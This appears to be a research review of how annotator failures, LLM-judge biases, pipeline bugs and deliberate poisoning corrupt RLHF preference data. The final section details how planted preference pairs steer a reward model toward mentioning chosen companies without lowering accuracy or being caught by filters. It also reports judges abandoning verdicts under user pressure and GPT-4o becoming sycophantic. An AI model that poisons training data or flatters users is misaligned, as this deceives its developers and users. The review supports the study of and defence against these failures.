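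Wu cites another study as evidence that choice blindness cannot be explained by people saying what they think the researcher wants. *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024) compared 18 autistic and 32 non-autistic adults, on the reasoning that autistic people tend to be less susceptible to social pressure and should report more swaps if politeness keeps others quiet. Both groups reported similarly few swaps. The study concludes only that social pressure is not the sole cause, which is a weaker claim than Wu's. It also notes that both groups caught so few swaps that a real difference might not have shown up.

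Some of Wu's workers also seem to have noticed the swaps without saying so. In a questionnaire after the task, 40% of the workers, about 20 people, showed some awareness of the swaps. Only 11 had objected during the task, so at least nine had apparently noticed something without writing it in the box. As with the photographs and faces, some may have worked it out only when they looked back.

### How firm were the choices?

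Some workers may not have cared which answer won. Wu did not ask workers to repeat the same comparisons, and lists the stability of preferences over time as a question for future work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this stability. Ten Prolific workers compared chatbot answers to their own earlier questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

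Nobody had tried to mislead these people, and the questions were their own, whereas Wu's workers were reading strangers' conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes how Anthropic collected the data, reports that the original HH-RLHF workers and Anthropic's researchers also agreed on the better answer only about 63% of the time. Many of the pairs were probably close calls. If a worker would have picked the other answer on another day, accepting a swap shows indifference more than a failure to recognize their own preference. Flipping the label on such a pair also misstates the worker's view less than flipping it on a clear one.

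Indifference can't explain every missed swap. When comparisons were repeated, three quarters of "much better" judgements held and the rest changed sides or became ties, whereas Wu's workers explicitly rejected fewer than one swap in ten. However, the two experiments measured different things over very different periods. To separate indifference from missed errors, a researcher would have to ask annotators how strong each preference was before the swap and repeat the comparison afterwards.

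No one appears to have replicated Wu's experiment. Ghafouri and colleagues share Wu's doubts about annotations, but they worked from existing datasets and did not swap anyone's choice. Wu offers the data on request, so other researchers could at least recode the 200 reasons. Fifty workers are enough to establish that detection is low on this page, but too few to compare kinds of worker. The answers they read were also much shorter than those in recent datasets, where answers often run to well over a thousand characters.

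### From a wrong page to a wrong label

Wu made the swap after the worker had clicked, on the page that asked for a reason. It changed what the worker saw, but the click still showed the worker's true preference. If Wu had trained a reward model on the 1,000 clicks, the swaps would not have flipped any labels.

The experiment measures how well annotators would work as a safeguard if a system recorded their choices incorrectly. The share of flipped labels left in a dataset is the share of choices the system swaps multiplied by the share of swaps that nobody reports. Suppose a platform swaps one choice in a thousand. If workers report 9% of the swaps, 0.091% of the labels end up flipped, compared with 0.04% if they report 60%. Both shares are tiny, and the reporting rate matters much less than how often the platform swaps choices. Wu created every swap, so the experiment doesn't measure how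 often platforms do this by mistake.

The missing number matters for Wu's larger argument. In Wu's reward-model training, between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal halved. With 91% of swaps unreported, a platform would have to swap about 18% of all choices for a sixth of the labels to be wrong. A bug could swap that many, but the workers' failure to report the swaps would only have let the bug continue, not caused it.

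Wu argues that an unreported swap corrupts the data whether or not the annotator noticed it, in reply to the objection that many people notice a swap and keep quiet. This is correct if the system has stored the wrong choice and only a complaint from the annotator would correct it.

If only the display is wrong, as in Wu's experiment, an annotator's silence does no harm, and an objection could do damage if the site responded by reversing a correctly stored choice. The reply also can't support Wu's broader claim that annotators' self-monitoring fails to detect how the procedure shapes their preferences. That claim depends heavily on whether the workers noticed, and the recalled reasons and the questionnaire suggest that a good number of them did.

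### Where a real choice could change sides

An annotator can catch a swap only if the system shows its result. In much of an annotation pipeline it doesn't.

| Stage | Possible fault | Would the annotator see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the pair | The page links each text to the other answer's ID | No, the page looks normal |
| Clicking | The annotator hits the wrong button, or the page registers the other answer | Yes, if the page marks the choice or continues from it |
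| Confirming or explaining | The page presents the rejected answer as the choice | Yes, and this is the case Wu tested |
| Combining several annotators' labels | A program records the wrong overall winner | No |
| Preparing the training file | A program reverses "chosen" and "rejected" | No |

To produce HH-RLHF, Anthropic's workers wrote their own messages to a chatbot and, after each message, chose which of two answers to continue from. If a choice had been swapped when the worker clicked, the worker would have had to reply to the rejected answer. That is probably harder to overlook than a single answer above a text box, though nobody has tested it. A typical conversation contained about four choices, and if the last one was swapped, the worker might have had no next turn in which to notice it.

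For part of the dataset, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which describes this work, explains that the model trained on these choices must give the more harmful answer the lower score. Each choice therefore has to be reversed after the worker makes it. About 44,000 of the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Anthropic lists came from this task. If a program had skipped the reversal, 27% of all the labels would have wrongly favoured the more harmful answer. There is no sign that this happened, but the workers could not have noticed if it had.

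Using several annotators protects against some of these faults. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average. They excluded pairs whose average rounded to zero from reward-model training.

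Suppose three annotators all prefer the first answer and a fault reverses one score. Scores of −2, −2 and 2 are four points apart, so the team discards the pair. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 are close enough to pass that test, but their average rounds to zero, so the pair still doesn't reach the reward model. With three annotators who agree on the winner, one reversed score can therefore remove a pair from the training data but can't flip its label. With four or five, the team will often drop the reversed score as an outlier and keep the pair. These checks don't catch a fault that affects every annotator's score for a pair or that occurs after the scores have been averaged.

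Written reasons can expose some of the remaining errors if the annotator writes them with both answers in view. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous version of the dataset, for which annotators had to call the answers "@Response 1" and "@Response 2". In a set of 6,618 reasons, one per pair, 98% mention both. If a reason begins by stating that the first response is better but the stored score favours the second, a program can find the contradiction without relying on anyone's memory. It would find nothing if the two answers had been swapped in the file, because the reason and the score would still agree. Only a detail in the reason, such as praise for a list that the first response no longer contains, would then reveal the swap.

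## Language-model judges told they had chosen the other answer

If human annotators accept wrong records of their choices, a developer might use language models instead. Wu tested fifteen language models. When a user calmly told the models that they had picked the other answer, most corrected the user almost every time. But when the user disagreed with the choice they had actually made, the typical model abandoned it in nine out of ten trials.

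A pipeline that sends the judge a pair of answers, stores the verdict and doesn't query the judge about it again never tells the judge that it chose the other answer. The bigger risk in such a pipeline is that many judges change their verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped.

### A false statement, pressure and a control

Wu gave each model 200 pairs from the test portion of HH-RLHF. The models came from eight providers and included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model picked an answer and explained why, then received one of three replies in the same conversation:

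- A false statement of its choice. If the model had picked B, the user wrote "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger.
- Pressure to change. The user named the model's real choice, called the other answer much better and added "I think you should reconsider".
- A control. The user wrote the same friendly sentence as in the false statement, but with the right letter.

Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials. Under pressure, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%.

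That median covers only thirteen models because Wu excluded DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. In the first run, which tested these two models, a coding error combined the user's pressure with a false statement of which answer the model had chosen. If a model gave in, it could have been yielding to the user or losing track of its own verdict. The error did not affect the two models' results for the false statement alone or the control.

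GPT-4o-mini, one of the fifteen models, graded every reply as a detection, an acceptance or ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded them again and agreed on 95.8% of the replies to false statements. A few grading errors could reorder the nine best models but couldn't account for the gap between 1.5% and 91.4%.

When a judge accepts a false statement about its choice, its explanation can look much like the confabulations in the face experiment. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false statements. In the remaining case, it had picked B for steering the conversation towards practical steps and had called A vague and repetitive. When told it had preferred A, it praised A as clear and specific and called B a confusing tangent.

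Wu's human workers had to rely on memory, whereas the models still had both answers, their verdict and their reasons in their context. The models' low acceptance rates therefore don't show that they know their own preferences better than people do.

### Re-reading, judging again or remembering

A model could reject a false statement about which answer it chose by checking its verdict in the transcript, or by comparing the answers again and reaching the same verdict. In principle, it could also use retained information about making the choice that isn't in the transcript.

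To test how much the written reasons mattered, Wu ran a version in which the model's first reply was only a letter. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of false statements in this version, up from 1.5%. Three other models accepted significantly more, one accepted fewer, and six stayed near perfect. The paper's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%", which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the fifteen models as a group.

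Wu concludes that some models only check the user's claim against their earlier text, while others re-examine the answers themselves. The first part is plausible, since a paragraph praising B contradicts "you preferred A" much more clearly than a single letter does. But the letter was still in the transcript, so a model that reliably re-read its verdict would have detected every false statement in both versions. DeepSeek-R1 must have overlooked the letter or accepted the user's claim over it. Wu had also removed its hidden reasoning, which left it with a verdict but not the reasons for it.

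The six steady models are harder to interpret, because they may have either read the letter or judged the pair again. Both would usually produce the same reply, since Wu ran the models at temperature 0, where they pick the most probable next word and so tend to give the same answer again. Deleting the letter before the second turn would distinguish the two explanations.

Another of Wu's results gives some evidence that models judge the answers again. Models accepted false statements about their choice more often when their first preference was "weak". A preference counted as weak if the model had picked the answer that the original human annotator rejected, so the false statement named the answer the human had preferred. A model that compared the two again might have accepted the statement because it now judged that answer to be better.

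In the simplest case, a model seems unable to remember a choice it has not written down. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. The transcript up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time, and its later answers were spread across the ten options. When the researchers wrote a particular secret choice into the context, the model answered with that choice with about 99.9% probability. A judge likewise can report its verdict only after producing it, and anyone who edits the transcript can change what it reports.

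### When the transcript itself is false

In Wu's study, the user made a false remark about an accurate record. Altering the record itself is closer to swapping the card, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,527 everyday questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept for each model only those it answered the same way in seven wordings. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

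They then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that favoured the option it normally rejects. This text was a passage of reasoning, the opening of an answer, or a complete earlier reply followed by the user's request for one final choice. After the model responded, they asked it whether someone had tampered with any of its text.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the type, and never flagged its real text as inserted. It detected forged earlier replies least often, about 9% of the time. In another 28% of those cases, it returned to its usual preference but still said that all the text was its own. In the remaining 63% or so, it went along with the forged choice and said the choice was its own. Indifference can't explain this, since the model had given the opposite answer seven times out of seven.

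Detection depended heavily on how the researchers asked. With the most effective prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the altered reasoning. In a separate test on real conversations, including some from HH-RLHF, Claude Opus 4.6 did best at telling original replies from replacements, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue a conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replaced reply.

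These are the closest published results for models newer than Wu's, but they concern preferences about games rather than choices between two answers. Nobody appears to have falsified a judge's verdict and then asked the judge about it.

### Do models notice changes to their own words?

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered each model's text while the model was still writing. Nineteen open-weight models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, answered 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli paired every question with 101 substitutes, which gave 10,100 trials per model, and had three language models vote on how the model reacted in each answer.

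Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of answers remarked on an odd word. Fewer than 0.1% overall, and 1.3% for the best model, stated that a word had been substituted. Between 62% and 97% of answers became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Models that commented usually gave an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been "trying to be playful", and Qwen2.5-14B attributed the word to a typo in the user's question.

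Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is higher when a model gives the words it writes a lower probability. Surprisal rose after the substitutions in all nineteen models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats per token. Cetoli takes this as a sign that every model registered the change internally, even when it didn't mention it. But a stray "scarf" makes any text harder to continue, regardless of who inserted it, so the rise is weak evidence that the models recognised interference. The benchmark also included no questions to the models about interference, and it didn't test any frontier models.

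In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that someone might have edited their reasoning. The models detected edits only modestly better than guessing, and no better than guessing without the warning. They did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own, which suggests they were noticing oddities more than recognizing their own reasoning. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions, but they almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step. A swapped verdict is probably more like a paraphrased step than an inserted one, because it still reads naturally.

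An Anthropic study, Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a more favourable result. Claude models read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind. Lindsey forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said it was an accident.

They could have inferred that from the text alone, since "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. To test whether they also relied on their earlier internal state, Lindsey added the model's activity pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 then often claimed it had intended the word and invented a reason for it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the forced word's pattern produced this effect more than adding an unrelated word's pattern. Adding the forced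 word's pattern after the word appeared did not have a similar effect.

What a model is about to say can leave a trace in its processing of the prompt, and the model can sometimes compare its output with that trace. This is the best candidate for how a model could remember its choice, although Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable. The ability was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

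A model may check whether it wrote an answer only when someone asks. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, instructed Llama-3.1-70B to answer a request and then report whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. They gave it open requests, such as "think of a food", and supplied the first few words of a specific answer, such as one about haggis. On five such topics, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced its stored processing of the request with that of a request that specifically matched the opening, such as one about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. The replacement had this effect even when they made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it assessed the opening. The model therefore seems to have compared the request with the answer only when it was about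 to report, rather than relying on a mismatch detected while writing.

### Giving way and holding on

Wu's 91.4% figure does not show why the models gave way, because the pressure always favoured the answer they had rejected and Wu included no neutral request to think again.

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judge 100 pairs of answers, then either repeated the question, asked neutrally for a second look or challenged the verdict. The challenges expressed doubt, cited experts who disagreed or argued for a particular answer. Verdicts hardly changed after a repeat or a neutral request, but the judges reversed 49% of them when a challenge favoured the rejected answer. Appeals to authority worked best. Dutta and Moharir class 64% of the reversals as harmful.

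In a further check, the challenge favoured an answer chosen without regard to the judge's verdict. The judges reversed 19.4% of the time, but they ended up on the favoured answer no more often than after a neutral request. If they had simply deferred to the user, they would have moved towards it. The challenge seems to have made the judges less consistent without moving them towards a particular answer, which is hard to reconcile with the 49%. Both judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

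Models can also show choice-supportive bias, which means favouring an option because one has already chosen it. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, let a model revise its answer to a question, with the original answer either visible or hidden. The model was more likely to keep its answer when that answer was visible.

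The bias disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from another model. It then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases with the other answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. The bias was therefore toward whatever answer the model took to be its own, which may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.5 so often stuck with a forged reply. When a developer asks a judge to double-check its verdict, the second verdict won't be independent unless the first is hidden.

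### What can go wrong in a single question

If the pipeline asks each question once, in a fresh conversation, nobody misstates the judge's choice or argues with it, and the judge has no earlier verdict to defend. But if a program misreads "B" as "A" when storing the verdict, the judge never sees the record and can't object, so the skill that nine of Wu's models showed doesn't help.

Order effects can occur when a judge is asked only one question. To measure them, researchers submit each pair of answers, A and B, twice, once in each order. A judge that picks the first answer both times has preferred A in one order and B in the other.

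Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, did this with four small open models on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer is objectively correct. The verdict changed on 31.5% to 50.4% of the pairs, depending on the model. On a subset of 100 pairs, swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts, while repeating the question in the same order changed none, so a developer who only repeated the question would have missed the inconsistency.

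When a verdict changes with the order of the answers, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If the developer shuffles the answers and asks once, about half of these pairs will get the wrong label. For Shaik and colleagues' judges, that is 16% to 25% of all pairs, not counting those they got wrong in both orders. The reward model learns the same errors from these labels as it would from corrupted ones, although strictly speaking they are not corrupted. If the developer always put the newest model's answer second, the errors would also be biased for or against that model.

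Larger judges do better on average. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the share of wins each gave to the first answer was from 50%. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of more than 10 points even though they were almost perfectly consistent on repeated questions.

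This measure can miss order effects, because a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on just as many scores zero. It gives only a minimum for the share of verdicts that depend on order. If the judge never calls a tie, that minimum is twice the gap. Swapping the answers would have changed GPT-5.4's verdict on at least 16.6% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6's minimum is under 1%, but the true share could be much higher.

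A judge's preference for one position also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected its verdict on 908 samples. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in just one.

The layout of the prompt may explain some of this variation. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, all cut to about the same relative length. When the judges had to pick a winner, 24% to 53% of verdicts changed with the order of the summaries. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. With the article at the top of the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders 52 times as often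 as it picked the second in both. With the article at the bottom, it picked the second in both orders 3.6 times as often as the first.

Newer models still have the problem. In *mimeo* (2026), judges compared the quality of answers in two experiments, with ties allowed. The table shows how often each judge gave the same verdict in both answer orders.

| Judge | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
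| gpt-5.6-terra-pro | 72% | 75% |
| grok-4.6 | 60% | 70% |
| claude-opus-5 | 54% | 75% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 32% | 35% |

Some of the disagreements were between a tie and a preference, which is less serious than a reversed winner. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with those from judges that had to pick a winner.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same question. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports this for two judges running on a commercial platform at temperature 0, whereas Shaik and colleagues saw no changes in models they ran on their own hardware. A pipeline that queries the judge only once can't detect this variation either.

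The obvious remedy for order effects is to ask in both orders and keep only the pairs on which the verdicts agree, but this doubles the number of queries. Zarei and colleagues reduced the disagreement by 44% to 65% by letting judges answer "Equal" and making them assess each criterion before deciding. This produces fewer labels, since an "Equal" verdict has no winner. Shaik and colleagues could partly predict from a model's internal activity whether a verdict would change, without asking again, but companies selling closed models don't give access to that activity.

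None of these methods detects a bias toward a property of the answer itself, such as its length. A judge that always prefers the longer text will pick the same answer in both orders. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the summaries' lengths, the longer one won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner.

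## Corruption by accident and on purpose

A scoring error in the UltraFeedback dataset gave some of the worst answers top marks. At OpenAI, a coding error reversed the reward itself in 2019, and in 2025 accurately recorded user ratings helped train ChatGPT to flatter people. Benchmark scores did not reveal any of these three problems. Researchers who corrupted preference data on purpose found that the usual accuracy test did not detect the corruption either.

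### The lowest scores became the highest

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected four answers to each of 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then rated every answer in two ways. In one, it saw all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In the other, it saw one answer at a time, wrote a critique and then gave an overall score of up to 10.

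Developers can turn either set of scores into preference labels. The Hugging Face team that trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small chat model, used the overall scores.

In November 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation software, sorted these examples by the score of the chosen answer and read the highest-scoring ones first. Many of the answers with a perfect 10 were bad. When the staff displayed GPT-4's critiques beside the scores, they found that the critiques were harshly negative. In one, GPT-4 faulted an answer for providing "no output". In another, it faulted a model that was supposed to turn a scientific fact into a question but instead asked whether it could help with anything else.

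dvsrepo (2023) reported in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that answers GPT-4 had given the lowest score, 1 or less, appeared in the dataset with a 10, an 8.0 or a 7.5. Nobody in the thread traced this to a line of code. But the critique preserves GPT-4's real judgement, so these labels are corrupted in the strict sense and not just poor judgements.

A colleague of dvsrepo then used a program to classify the critiques as positive or negative, and found about 1,800 examples in which the top-scored answer had a 10 and a negative critique. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* gives a count of about 2,000 problem examples, or 3% of the prompts. Both figures are rough, because the program rated the "no output" critique as strongly positive. A developer who took one pair per prompt would have had up to 2,000 flipped labels. One who used all six possible pairs could have had about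 6,000, since each misread answer appears in three of them.

Wu gives a much larger figure, writing that the bug caused corrected ratings to pick a different winner in nearly half of all examples. That figure probably comes from Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, which reports a different winner in about 30,000 of 63,000 examples when the average of the four aspect scores replaces the overall score. This replacement removes the error but also changes the criterion. GPT-4 produced the aspect scores and the overall scores from different prompts, and they would often disagree even if every number had been stored correctly. The known errors could explain only about 7% of the changed winners.

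The error may have left a trace in the original paper. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the overall scores, and it agreed with 62.0% of human choices on WebGPT, a set of question-answering comparisons. Their main model, which used the averaged aspect scores, reached 65.2%. They suggested that rating each aspect separately was more precise. If they trained on the same faulty scores that they released, the error is another candidate, though the comparison can't separate the two. Their loss would have made it slightly worse:

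−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here m is the difference between the two annotated scores, rescaled to at most 1. A larger m requires a larger reward margin between the two answers. A 1 misread as a 10 therefore counts as a decisive win, and training pushes the reward model harder in the wrong direction than an ordinary flipped label would.

Even so, the model trained on overall scores averaged 69.9% across four test sets, more than ten points above the best earlier open model with a full set of results. Removing the error later also made little visible difference, so a developer watching these scores would have had no reason to inspect the dataset. Argilla trained Notus with nearly the same recipe as Zephyr, but used labels from the averaged aspect scores. Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on the benchmark AlpacaEval, against 90.6% for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against Zephyr's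 7.34.

### A reversed sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive tone. Annotators picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. The policy maximised the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, as is usual in RLHF. The penalty kept the text natural.

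While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, that alone would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The resulting policy sought the lowest scores while still writing fluent English. The first reversal may have applied to the whole expression, which would have turned the penalty into a bonus for strange text, and the second may have turned it back into a penalty.

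The best policy multiplies each continuation's original probability by e^(r/β), and the reversal changed this factor to e^(−r/β). Suppose two continuations were equally likely before training, their scores differ by two points, and β is 1. Correct training makes the better one about seven times as likely as the worse one, and reversed training swaps the two.

The team had told annotators to rate sexually explicit text very low, so it had some of the lowest scores. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent.

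This accident could have happened even if every label was correct. Flipping the label on every preference pair would have had the same effect, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the flipped labels learns −r instead of r. This is worse than flipping half the labels at random, which leaves them with no information, because fully flipped labels consistently mark what the annotators dislike as preferred.

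The researchers were asleep during the run, so they discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later wished that any annotator could have halted the training, as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling the Andon cord.

That suggestion makes sense if annotators could see what the policy was writing, as they did in the team's "online" runs, where they rated fresh output during training. If this was such a run, their honest low ratings would have made matters worse. The reward model would have become better at recognising what they hated, and the faulty code was rewarding the policy for writing it. The reward model's score, if logged before the code reversed it, would have fallen steadily.

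Slower faults in the same project went unnoticed. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that ratings typically came back within about 30 minutes, and that the team often didn't learn their quality had dropped until training was complete. By the time the team identified a careless annotator, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that person's choices. The labels were also hard to check by eye. On the sentiment task, the researchers chose the same continuation as the hired annotators only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

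### Ratings that rewarded flattery

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become fawning, and the company withdrew the update, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports.

OpenAI says that the GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Some summaries attribute the whole episode to the thumbs ratings, but OpenAI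 says only that several changes may each have contributed.

Nothing in this account suggests that labels were swapped. When a user enjoyed a flattering answer and clicked thumbs-up, the system recorded a thumbs-up, so an audit comparing stored ratings with the original clicks would have found no discrepancy. But the ratings measured how an answer felt in the moment, and OpenAI wanted an assistant that would still be useful later. Collecting more ratings wouldn't have helped, because more users would have reacted the same way. This is the same problem as the annotator who always prefers the longer answer, on the scale of ChatGPT's user base.

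The weight given to such a signal matters as much as its content. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the primary reward and loses by 0.6 on the user signal. With equal weights, the honest answer scores 0.4 higher overall, but doubling the weight of the user signal puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning will always favour whichever objective is easiest to improve, and that flattery was the easy one here. This is plausible, but it rests on intuition.

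Before the launch, some experienced OpenAI staff who tried out the new model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI calls these trials "vibe checks", and Willison (2025) quotes the company describing them as a way to catch what automated tests miss. But the testers had not been specifically told to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation used for launch decisions measured it. OpenAI launched the model because offline benchmarks looked good and users preferred it in A/B tests, which give different users different versions.

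The A/B tests were poorly suited to settling that doubt because they measured ChatGPT users' immediate reactions, the same kind of signal the update had partly been trained on. A model that had learned to exploit those reactions would be expected to do well in the tests.

### Altering labels and adding pairs

Someone who wants to corrupt preference data can alter existing labels or add new pairs. Altering labels leaves the size and wording of the dataset unchanged, so there is no unfamiliar text to find. It also limits the attacker to the answers already in the dataset. If none of them mentions a particular booking agency, flipping labels gives the reward model no direct examples of an answer being preferred that mentions the agency. An attacker who adds pairs can write whatever text the attack requires, but someone inspecting the data could find that text.

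The clearest measurements concern added pairs. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They used six such targets and two datasets, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), whose labels come from Reddit votes. After training, they tested how often the reward model scored an answer with the desired mention above the answer people had originally preferred.

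| | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs added | 2,000 (4.6%) | 3,500 (1%) |
| Desired mention wins, clean reward model | 22.2% | 64.7% |
| Desired mention wins, poisoned reward model | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs, clean | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs, poisoned | 71.8% | 72.7% |

The clean results affect how to read the headline range of 80.4% to 95.2%, which covers favourable and unfavourable mentions separately. On SHP, the clean reward model already scored the planted answers higher almost two times in three, perhaps because a language model had written them and they read better than Reddit replies. The attack added 25 percentage points there and 66 on HH-RLHF. Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall in either case, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the attack.

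In most of the experiments, training the policy for one round on the answers the reward model scored highest doubled the frequency of the desired mentions. The shares in the table understate how much planted data the policy was trained on, because Baumgärtner and colleagues also put planted answers into the examples it learned to imitate before any reward was involved. Planted answers made up 5.1% of these examples in the SHP data and 2.3% in the HH-RLHF data. Keeping these examples separate from the reward model's training data weakened the attack. Automatic filters had trouble detecting the planted answers because they closely resembled the originals.

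Baumgärtner and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which another team flipped selected labels so that the reward model scored longer answers higher. The policy trained with that reward model then wrote longer answers. This is a milder result than a planted opinion, but the attack required no new text.

### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Experiments like these can show that an attack works, but not that a dataset is safe, because a failed attack rules out only one choice of labels. There are more than 10^240 ways to choose 100 labels out of 10,000. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change of up to K labels can produce a given result, so it covers all the possible choices at once.

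Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) derive such a guarantee for DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, where "offline" means that the preference labels are fixed before training starts. Their argument begins with the weights that decide how far each label moves the margin. For the flight pair, the weights were 0.1 for the correct label and 0.9, in the opposite direction, for the flipped one, so flipping the label changes the push by 1.0. At a margin of 0.5, the weights are about 0.38 and 0.62, and the change is again 1.0. The change is the same at every margin because the two weights are the probabilities of the two possible choices, which must sum to one.

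This makes the effect of a flip easy to bound if the policy has a simple form. Yang and colleagues assume a log-linear policy, in which each answer has a fixed vector of numerical features with a geometric length of at most 1, and training adjusts only the weights on those features. Flipping a label then shifts the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the next training step, by β times the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. That difference has a length of at most 2, so one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β.

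Now suppose an attacker wants training to end at one particular policy. Let G be the length of the gradient at that policy when all the labels are clean. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so the flips must cancel all of G between them. The attacker therefore needs at least

G / (2β)

flips. If G is 40 and β is 0.1, that is 200, and no set of 199 flips can succeed however cleverly the attacker picks them. A smaller β makes each flip weaker and raises the number.

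The proof also needs a regularisation term, a penalty that pulls the weights towards those of the reference model and gives training a single possible end point. Real language models fit these assumptions poorly because their internal features change as they learn. Yang and colleagues note that for such models the effect of a flip generally depends on the model's state at the time. A similar identity holds for a reward model, but only if its scores are a linear function of fixed features.

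Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only one exact target policy. Someone promoting a booking agency would accept any of the many policies that recommend it, so a useful certificate would have to rule out all of them. The paper's version for near misses allows a small leftover gradient of length ε and lowers the minimum to (G − ε) / (2β), but it measures closeness by that gradient, not directly by the policy's outputs. Both versions assume a dataset of fixed size, so neither restricts an attacker who adds pairs.

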